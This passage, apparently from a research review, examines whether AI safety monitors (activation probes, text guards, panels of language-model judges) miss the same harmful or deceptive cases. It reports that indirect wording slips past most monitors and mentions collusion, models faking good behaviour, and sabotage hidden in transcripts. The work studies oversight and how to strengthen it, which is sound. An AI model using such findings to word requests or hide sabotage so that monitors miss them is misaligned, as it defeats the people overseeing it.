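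Both problems can still occur in one set of monitors, because they can affect different pairs of monitors and different kinds of case. A developer might deploy the six closely correlated probes from Natarajan and colleagues, which cover behaviors such as evasion and exaggeration, and count them as six separate deception monitors. On many cases they would work almost like a single monitor. If they also resembled the truth probes that Ying and colleagues tested, all six could fail on sycophantic lies. Nobody has tested those six probes on that data, but neither result rules this out.

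Adding a probe trained on sycophantic lies would fill the gap, but it would be the only monitor for such lies, so any it missed would go undetected. A backup would have to catch lies that this probe misses. A transfer test can show whether a candidate backup detects sycophantic lies, but not whether it catches the ones this probe misses.

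## Do monitors that read the same model miss the same cases?

Transfer tests evaluate monitors one at a time, so they can't show whether monitors miss the same cases. The closest published measurement of shared misses is Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, which compared the misses of seven monitors on the same harmful requests. Three of the monitors read the activations of the same model.

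### Seven monitors on the same requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, differing only in how plainly the aim is stated. Two language models checked every set of three. Two people also checked a sample of 100 sets, and one judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% of them, the other in 100%. They often couldn't tell which of the direct and blunt versions was blunter, so comparing indirect wording with the other two is more reliable than comparing direct with blunt.

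The monitored model was Gemma 4 31B. Karne drew eight replies to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in the indirect version, 71 in the direct version and 12 in the blunt version. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated an answer as harmful when compared with the original request, so the softer wording had not simply made the requests milder. A monitor matters most on these 344, because flagging a request that the model refuses anyway adds little.

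Four of the monitors are text guards, which are separate language models that judge a request from its text alone. The other three read Gemma's activations. One is a linear probe on the request's last token, and one is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The third, Latent Guard, checks whether a request's activation is closer to the average for known harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations. The middle columns of the table refer to the indirect versions:

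| Monitor | What it reads | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Attention probe | Gemma's activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | Gemma's activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |
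| Linear probe | Gemma's activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused. When Karne pooled the text guards, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm, which suggests that it didn't arise just because Gemma answered milder kinds of request. The gap also appeared with a second monitored model, Qwen3-32B, for every guard except gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught indirect requests about equally often whether Qwen answered or refused them. The activation monitors missed more than three quarters of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, but their AUROCs on indirect requests were 0.83 to 0.92, so AUROC was little indication of how many they would miss.

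### How often two monitors missed the same request

Karne also tested all 21 pairs of monitors, counting a request as caught if either monitor flagged it. Two monitors together produce more false alarms than one, so for a fair comparison Karne raised the thresholds until each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, 15 pairs missed more of the 344 requests than they would have if the two monitors' misses were independent. No pair beat the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 153 requests. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184.

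Karne's explanation, that the monitors miss the same kind of request, is incomplete. If the misses of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been independent, the pair would still have missed about 149 requests, barely fewer than 153. Most of the benefit disappeared because each monitor needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared budget. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the pair missed only 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of accepting a flag from either, beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs. That pair was again WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133 requests with averaging.

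The counts at each monitor's own 1% threshold also show whether reading the same model makes misses more alike. Putting them into the joint-miss formula gives these correlations:

| What the two monitors read | Pairs | Average correlation of misses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read Gemma's activations | 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Both read only text | 6 | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.51 |
| One reads activations, one reads text | 12 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.51 |

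The three monitors that use Gemma's activations have more strongly correlated misses than the average pair of monitors. But Karne also built all three from the same collection of labelled prompts, WildGuardMix, so the higher correlation could come from the examples as easily as from the activations. The two highest correlations, both 0.51, are between monitors that don't share a representation: WildGuard with Qwen3Guard, and Qwen3Guard with the attention probe on Gemma.

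The lowest correlations mostly involve gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over a written policy before it gives a verdict. Its correlations with the three activation monitors are only 0.01 to 0.13. They are probably low partly because its verdicts are noisy. Between 17% and 25% of them changed from one run to the next, so Karne had to take the majority verdict of three runs.

These correlations are lower than an operator would see in mixed traffic, because nearly all of the 344 requests are indirect. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of all indirect requests and 94% of blunt ones, while the linear probe flagged 43% and 94%. Suppose half of the harmful traffic is indirect and half is blunt, and the two monitors' misses are independent within each half. Both monitors would still miss the same 24% of requests, compared with 14% if their misses were independent across all the harmful traffic, because indirect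 wording makes both more likely to miss a request.

### Evidence from inside the model and the guards

To see why wording has this effect, Karne measured a "harm reading" inside Gemma, which is how far an activation lies along the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, in standard deviations of ordinary harmless prompts. Among indirect requests, those that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 and those that it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests, the reading was on average 3.8 lower in the softer version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version of the same request. Latent Guard flags a request when this reading exceeds 2.1. When softer wording lowers the reading, Gemma tends to answer and Latent Guard tends not to flag the request.

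Qwen3Guard doesn't use Gemma's activations, but Karne found a similar direction in Qwen3Guard's own network, and the same 344 requests lost 2.1 units along it. Karne then took the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests and added it to the activations for other indirect requests, without changing their text. Qwen3Guard had caught 26% of those requests. It flagged 91% with half of the average change added and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 26% and 28%.

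Two variations suggest that the guard responds to bluntness itself. When Karne removed the part of the change that lay along the harm direction, a full step still raised the flag rate to 85%. A change computed only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the rate to 96%. However, Karne tested only one guard and one way of finding directions, and information about harm may lie along directions that Karne did not remove. Karne calls the result consistent with the explanation rather than proof of it.

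### What retraining fixed and what it cost

If the monitors have learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, different training examples should correct them. Karne fine-tuned versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, kept 197 for testing, and reset each version's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. The training data for every version also included harmless prompts.

| Training examples | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Average caught on 24 other benchmarks |
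|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

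Training on harmful requests at all three levels almost eliminated the misses, but the guard began to flag harmless requests that were phrased indirectly, because all the indirect text in its training data was harmful. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels fixed most of that. The remaining problem is false alarms on harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, such as a question about killing a computer process. The last version halved those false alarms, but it caught 23% of requests in persuasive wording, down from 36% in the previous version.

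Developers often try to reduce false alarms by training on "hard negatives", safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Karne added 1,350 of them to training data that contained the harmful requests in their original wording, the guard's catch rate on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. Most of these safe prompts were indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Training several monitors on the same hard negatives might give them all this weakness.

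Karne retrained Llama Guard 3 with similar results but did not retrain any monitor that reads Gemma's activations. Schwarz's probes improved greatly after training on matched harmful and legitimate requests, which suggests that retraining would work for those monitors too.

### A shared cue without a shared representation

Some of the excess joint misses could come from hard cases alone, because Karne had no control group for difficulty and the independence prediction used as the baseline treats all 344 requests as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimated agreement between models beyond chance can virtually disappear under a different baseline or a different selection of models and questions. But most of the requests were not too hard for a monitor to catch. After retraining on better examples, one of the guards that had missed them caught 89% of similar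 requests.

A shared representation can't be the main explanation either. The four text guards run on their own networks rather than on Gemma's activations, yet several missed many of the same requests as the probes. These monitors all appear to treat explicit wording as evidence of harm. If two monitors both learned from examples in which harmful requests are usually blunt, moving one to a separate dictionary or a different model would still leave both relying on that cue.

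Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, support this reading with 15 open models. They trained activation probes and simple text classifiers on the same 4,000 labelled prompts, then tested them on harmful requests reworded to look safer and harmless requests reworded to look worse. Small neural probes on the activation at the request's last token had a median AUROC of 0.809. The same kind of classifier on sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text, had 0.811. On average, then, the probes gained little from using activations instead of text.

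The one clear exception was requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where linear probes beat the corresponding embedding classifier by 0.11 in AUROC and did better in all 15 models. The comparison covers detection rates, so it doesn't show whether a probe and a text classifier with similar scores miss the same requests.

Where a monitor reads the model mattered more when the monitor was compared with the model's own refusals. Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard at the end of the request and at the last token before the reply, where the model's decision to refuse is already readable. To test whether the scores followed that decision, they took prompts that one model refused and another answered. Their statistic is zero if the monitors on both models respond only to something the models share, and positive if each monitor follows its own model. It was 0.04 at the end of the request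 and 0.23 just before the reply. The model's own probability of beginning with a refusal scored 0.45.

On the reworded requests, the monitor at the later position caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals at the same rate of false alarms. But it flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and only 18% of those it answered. Even the 18% overstates how well the monitor catches requests the model answers, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. A monitor at that position is therefore a poor backup for the model's refusals.

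Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards. Two probes at different depths of one network had the highest correlation of any pair, but at 0.646 it was barely above the baseline of 0.620.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

Researchers were testing the idea that shared parts cause shared failures before anyone applied it to monitors of language models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) called it the component-sharing hypothesis: if systems share training data or a pretrained model, they will fail the same people more often. They were concerned that every employer's software might reject the same job applicant. But their experiments are relevant to oversight because the systems had different tasks, as monitors for deception, bias and dangerous capability do.

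They measured how often every system failed the same person and divided this by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For two monitors, this ratio is J/(p₁p₂), and a value of 1 means independence.

The first experiments varied whether classifiers shared training data. With US census records, for example, one classifier predicted whether a person had a job, another predicted income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted whether the person had health insurance. Either all three learned from the same people, or each had its own sample from the same population. Learning from the same people generally made the classifiers fail together more often but hardly changed their individual error rates. In some exceptions, the classifiers with separate samples failed together more often.

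The evidence that sharing a model makes classifiers fail together is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch, fine-tuned others from a pretrained image model called CLIP, and trained the rest as linear probes on CLIP with its weights frozen. The classifiers trained from scratch failed together most, although the hypothesis predicts that they would do so least. They may have picked up the same quirks because they had learned only from the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had learned from a much larger collection.

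Of the two groups that used CLIP, linear probes on the frozen model failed together more than fine-tuned classifiers did, as predicted. Probes' failures were also the most alike in a test with the language model RoBERTa on four text-classification tasks. Each task used different texts, so the test could only compare failure rates for texts about men and texts about women, not failures on the same text. A third method, which fine-tunes under 0.1% of the model's weights, produced failures about as similar as full fine-tuning did. How much two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how similar their failures will be.

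Of these results, the one for linear probes is the most similar to the case of monitors that share activations. But the experiments did not include probes on separate frozen models, so the reason the probes failed together is unclear. It may be that they used the same representation, or that a linear probe is too simple to handle certain photographs whatever representation it uses.

Later studies mostly support a weaker form of the hypothesis, that sharing is one of several causes of joint failure. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined systems already in use and found that when one system failed a user, it was more likely that all the others would fail the same user. The increase was 37% when the most accurate system failed and about 16% when the least accurate one did, which is the pattern we would expect if some cases were harder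 than others for every system. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) fine-tuned one pretrained model on different datasets and found correlated errors mainly where the datasets were similar.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 349 language models' answers to the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added about 8. Accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither developer nor architecture. Two monitors that both miss a case have always given the same wrong answer, so the relevant measure for monitors is instead how often both are wrong. On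 that measure, Gorbett and colleagues found that probes on different models were no more independent than the models' text answers.

In theory, shared training data should also matter. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by randomness in training, which retraining on the same data can reduce, from failures caused by the data. Suppose one kind of deception makes up a share p of all cases. A shared sample of n examples contains none of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, that probability is 37% for 1,000 examples and 0.7% for 5,000. If the sample contains none, every monitor trained on it lacks direct evidence about that kind of deception, whichever representation it reads and however often the developer retrains it.

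### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared deception, bias and dangerous-capability monitors on one dictionary with the same monitors on separate dictionaries. Karne's monitors all look for harmful requests, and none uses a dictionary. Bommasani and colleagues' classifiers had different tasks, but they were not looking for misconduct, and the comparison did not include separate frozen representations. How much risk comes specifically from sharing a dictionary is therefore unknown.

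The main obstacle is probably finding enough answers that are deceptive, biased and dangerous at once, like the virology laboratory's rejection letter. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad cases, and the true correlation between two monitors' misses is 0.43 if they share a dictionary and 0.21 if they use separate ones. These are the averages from Karne's activation pairs and mixed pairs. Two monitors would then miss the same case 4.9% of the time with a shared dictionary and 2.9% with separate ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,500 such answers for each group. Scoring both groups on the same answers could reduce that number.

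## What kinds of diversity reduce joint misses?

If monitors that share a part can fail together, the obvious remedy is to build them differently. The argument is that every monitor misses some bad cases, but monitors of different designs miss different ones, so a developer who runs several designs and reviews whatever any of them flags will miss fewer of them than with any one design.

Every monitor misses some cases. Whether different designs miss different cases depends on how they differ, and differences that seem large often have little effect on which cases they miss. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms. In Karne's comparison, the added false alarms cancelled the benefit of accepting a flag from either of two monitors.

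### Programs written separately

The best-known test of the idea is the software experiment described earlier, which Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote the 27 programs, which use radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers later traced most of the joint failures to a few mistakes, mainly in geometry.

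In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write, run and correct code. They gave the original specification to 23 language models in five agent systems and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million random inputs, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

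Using different programming languages did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Only 21 programs failed at all, and of the 146 pairs of these written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using different agent systems didn't help much either, as 87 of the 158 pairs produced by different systems had identical failures.

The most common mistake lies in the choice of method, so a program can repeat it in any language. Part of the task is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs found the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs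 report that they don't.

Diversity still helped, because voting removed the mistakes that only one program made. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. Average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. Within each language, there were exactly 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed, so those failures probably come from one widespread fault that voting did not remove.

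Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be as rare as life-critical software requires, experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently.

### Activations or text, same family or different family

Gorbett and colleagues tested two kinds of diversity that a monitor developer might try: reading activations instead of text, and using models from different families. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about short passages, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

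The text monitor was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The main probe used the direction in the final layer from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones. The researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both monitors accepted. For monitors meant to flag false claims, this is the joint-miss rate.

A model that answers "Yes" to almost everything will often agree with another such model, and at their natural thresholds the text monitors had a false agreement of 30.2%. For a fairer comparison, the team adjusted each text monitor so that it accepted as many claims as the probe on the same model. The joint-miss formula then splits the result into two parts:

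| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Fewer errors accounted for 3.9 of the 4.2 percentage points that the probes gained. Their remaining errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers. Ordinary logistic probes gave a similar result, with false agreement falling from 14.5% to 8.8%. The gain varied by dataset, as probes halved false agreement on popular misconceptions but did not reduce it on simple facts.

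The comparison favours the probes because they, unlike the text monitors, were trained on labelled claims. It may also have put them at a disadvantage, since both probes in a pair learned from the same claims. To check this, the team trained the two probes on separate halves of the data. The correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not fall for the others, and false agreement stayed the same.

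Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it modestly has a small effect, which a slightly less accurate partner can cancel. Two of the families each contained only one model, a relatively inaccurate one, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without those models, the improvement from mixing families was still only about one percentage point with one type of probe, and there was none with the other.

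Individual pairs differed far more, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore learn more by measuring the joint errors of particular pairs than by choosing monitors from different families.

### What opposite claims can reveal

Measuring joint errors normally requires labels. Gorbett and colleagues' label-free check, described earlier, counts the pairs of opposite claims for which both monitors accept both claims. This count gives only a minimum for false agreement.

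The count leaves out shared flips, in which both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one. Swapping the true and false labels on such a pair wouldn't change either monitor's verdicts, so more unlabelled data can't help count these flips unless the developer assumes something about how the monitors err.

Without labels, the only valid upper limit on false agreement is the share of pairs in which both monitors accept the same claim. This limit is nearly useless because good monitors both accept most true claims. For probes, the median limit ranged from 56% to 99% across datasets, while median false agreement ranged from 0% to 15%.

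The minimum is also least informative for monitors that seldom contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most like to use. The probes in this test seldom did, because they had learned from both claims in each pair. On three of the four datasets with suitable opposites, shared flips made up 23% to 73% of their false agreements. The check seemed to work much better on text answers, where it revealed 71% to 98% of shared errors, but this was partly because the models tended to say "Yes" to both claims. After adjustment for that tendency, it revealed 30% to 78%. The check also depends on well-formed opposites. If both claims in a pair are true, two monitors that correctly accept them will appear to share an error.

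The check is therefore better at proving that a problem exists than at ruling one out. On those same three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' adjusted text answers both accepted were false, but the check could confirm only 2% to 11% without labels.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

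Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity after allowing for chance. Their measure builds on

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of κ, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, κ is 0.5. The paper's version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

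One study tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after it controlled for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Choosing more capable monitors may therefore make their errors more correlated, although joint misses can still fall because each monitor errs less often.

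Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that number above about 2.6, which is 1 divided by the average correlation.

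The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Using judges from different families again helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs were all judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

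Instead of taking a majority vote, an operator could have a person review every item on which the judges disagree. On the main dataset, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, so about 29 errors would get through. That is far fewer than the best judge's 282, but people would have to review the other 681 items.

Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the panel's shortfall, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. Some items may be easy for people but hard for nearly every language model, so shared difficulty could explain more of the correlation than Kohli concludes.

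### Listing the conditions under which each safeguard fails

When nobody can measure joint failure directly, a developer can at least list what would defeat each safeguard. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems safe:

- RLHF, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer
- RLAIF, which uses another AI's preferences instead
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor labels the examples for a stronger model
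- debate between two AIs before a human judge
- representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts such as honesty
- iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and train a stronger one on the results
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals

They then rated each technique against seven conditions:

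| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
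| Narrow bad training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Safety training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training) share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three adds less protection than three techniques that fail independently would. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai see more promise in combining those two.

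Dung and Mai call these ratings exploratory. They are judgements, and they don't always match the paper's discussion. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they rate it as prone to neither. Most of the techniques are ways of training a model, not monitors. But a developer could make the same kind of table for monitors, with conditions such as "the request is in Swahili" or "the encoder was not trained on this format", and use it to decide which joint failures to test first.

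### When a better shared tool makes the whole worse

A shared tool can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives and never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the list's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, its first choice would often still be available.

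The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. Second, a firm must do better, on average, when the rival that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose, even though they would hire better people overall without it.

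The same loss could occur in an audit. Suppose one transcript in a large batch contains sabotage, and two reviewers have time to read one transcript each. A shared monitor ranks the sabotaged transcript first 60% of the time and second 10% of the time, so if the reviewers read its top two transcripts, they find the sabotage 70% of the time. If each reviewer has an independent monitor that ranks it first 50% of the time, they find it at least 75% of the time. A reviewer working alone would do better with the shared monitor, finding it 60% of the time rather than 50%.

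The theorem applies only to algorithms that are somewhat better than the alternatives. If the shared monitor ranked the sabotaged transcript first 80% of the time, it would beat the two independent monitors.

Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate hiring by 20 firms. Each firm picked one of 20 language models at random and interviewed the applicants that the model ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom every model was right to reject, so not all of the gap is due to shared errors.

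### What each remedy removes and costs

A developer who can afford one change should choose it according to the suspected cause of the joint misses:

| Change | What it can remove | What the monitors still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Gaps peculiar to one dictionary | The activations, the labelled examples and the training objective | Training and running a second dictionary |
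| Another layer | Gaps in what one layer encodes | The monitored model and the examples | Little computing, but another round of testing |
| Another training set | A misleading cue in the examples | The activations and any dictionary | New labelled examples |
| Another model | Faults in one model's activations | Similar training text and examples | Running a second model on all traffic |
| Another evidence source | False or missing information in one input | Errors that appear in both sources | Access to separate records |
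| A human check | Some errors common to learned monitors | Cases that are hard for people too | Time, so people can check only a few cases |

The smallest changes are to train the dictionary with another seed or to read from another layer. Nobody appears to have tested whether monitors on dictionaries from different seeds miss different cases. For layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed's result for two probes at different depths, described earlier, is mildly discouraging.

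New training data helps only if it breaks the link between the misconduct and the misleading cue, as it did for Karne's retrained guard. A second sample from the same source will usually contain the same cue, which may be why training Gorbett and colleagues' probes on separate halves of the data made so little difference. A developer therefore has to identify the cue before collecting new examples.

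A second model protects against faults in the first model's activations, including faults an update introduces. The results on model families suggest that it helps much less with cases that are difficult for language models in general.

Giving a monitor a new source of evidence changes which errors it can detect. In the virology laboratory example, the model's answer gives a plausible reason for rejecting the candidate, and a monitor that reads only the answer has nothing to check it against. Checking the reason against her application could show that it is false, however the answer is worded. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that a shared evidence source predicted joint failure better than a shared model family did.

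Some checks don't need a learned monitor. A short script could compare the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women. It might reveal a pattern that every monitor had missed, though it couldn't show that any one letter was biased. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar point about software security, where rule-based tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. They don't help with other faults, and they can't detect when someone has specified the wrong rule.

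People are another source of independent judgement. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew each person's answer at random from all the answers to an item, so the estimate ignores any habits that particular reviewers share. Ghanem adds that a person who sees a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, so reviewers should judge a case before they see the monitors' scores.

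People can't read all the traffic, and if they read a random 1% of the answers that no monitor flagged, they will find only about 1% of the joint misses. But the developer can use that sample to estimate how common joint misses are, which isn't possible with the monitors alone.

### One excellent monitor or several weaker ones?

Defenders of a shared monitor can reply that accuracy matters more than diversity. A monitor that misses 2% of bad cases beats two that each miss 20%. If those two err independently, 4% of bad cases get past both, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% do.

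Much of the evidence supports this reply. Kohli's best judge matched or beat the whole panel, and Jha (2026) found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that the monitors' skill mattered more than their model family. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations of two models to find shared errors among the claims that both models' probes had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 on new ones. Using only the better of the two sets of activations worked just as well. More accurate truth probes reached 0.90 without ever seeing a label for shared errors, so in this test a better monitor was more useful than a classifier built to detect joint failure.

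The reply is weaker as an argument against adding a monitor. Suppose a developer keeps the monitor that misses 2% and adds one that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses. The share missed by both is about 1%, half of what the first monitor misses alone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms the second monitor adds. The developer also needs labelled cases to know which monitor is excellent, and a monitor that is excellent on English conversations may not be on Swahili ones.

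When monitors look for different kinds of misconduct, whether a shared encoder or separate monitors work better can depend on the case. In the earlier example, the shared encoder garbles 2% of cases, and each of the three monitors that use it misses 6.7% of bad cases overall. Suppose that three separate monitors each miss 20%, independently of one another. If an answer is biased but neither deceptive nor dangerous, only the bias monitor should flag it, so the shared encoder is better, with 6.7% missed instead of 20%. If an answer is biased, deceptive and dangerous at once, separate monitors are better, because all three miss it 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the three on the shared encoder. But if some cases were hard for all the separate monitors, and their misses therefore had a correlation of just 0.1, all three would miss the same answer about 1.9% of the time under a standard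 statistical model (the beta-binomial). The shared encoder would then be better for both kinds of answer.
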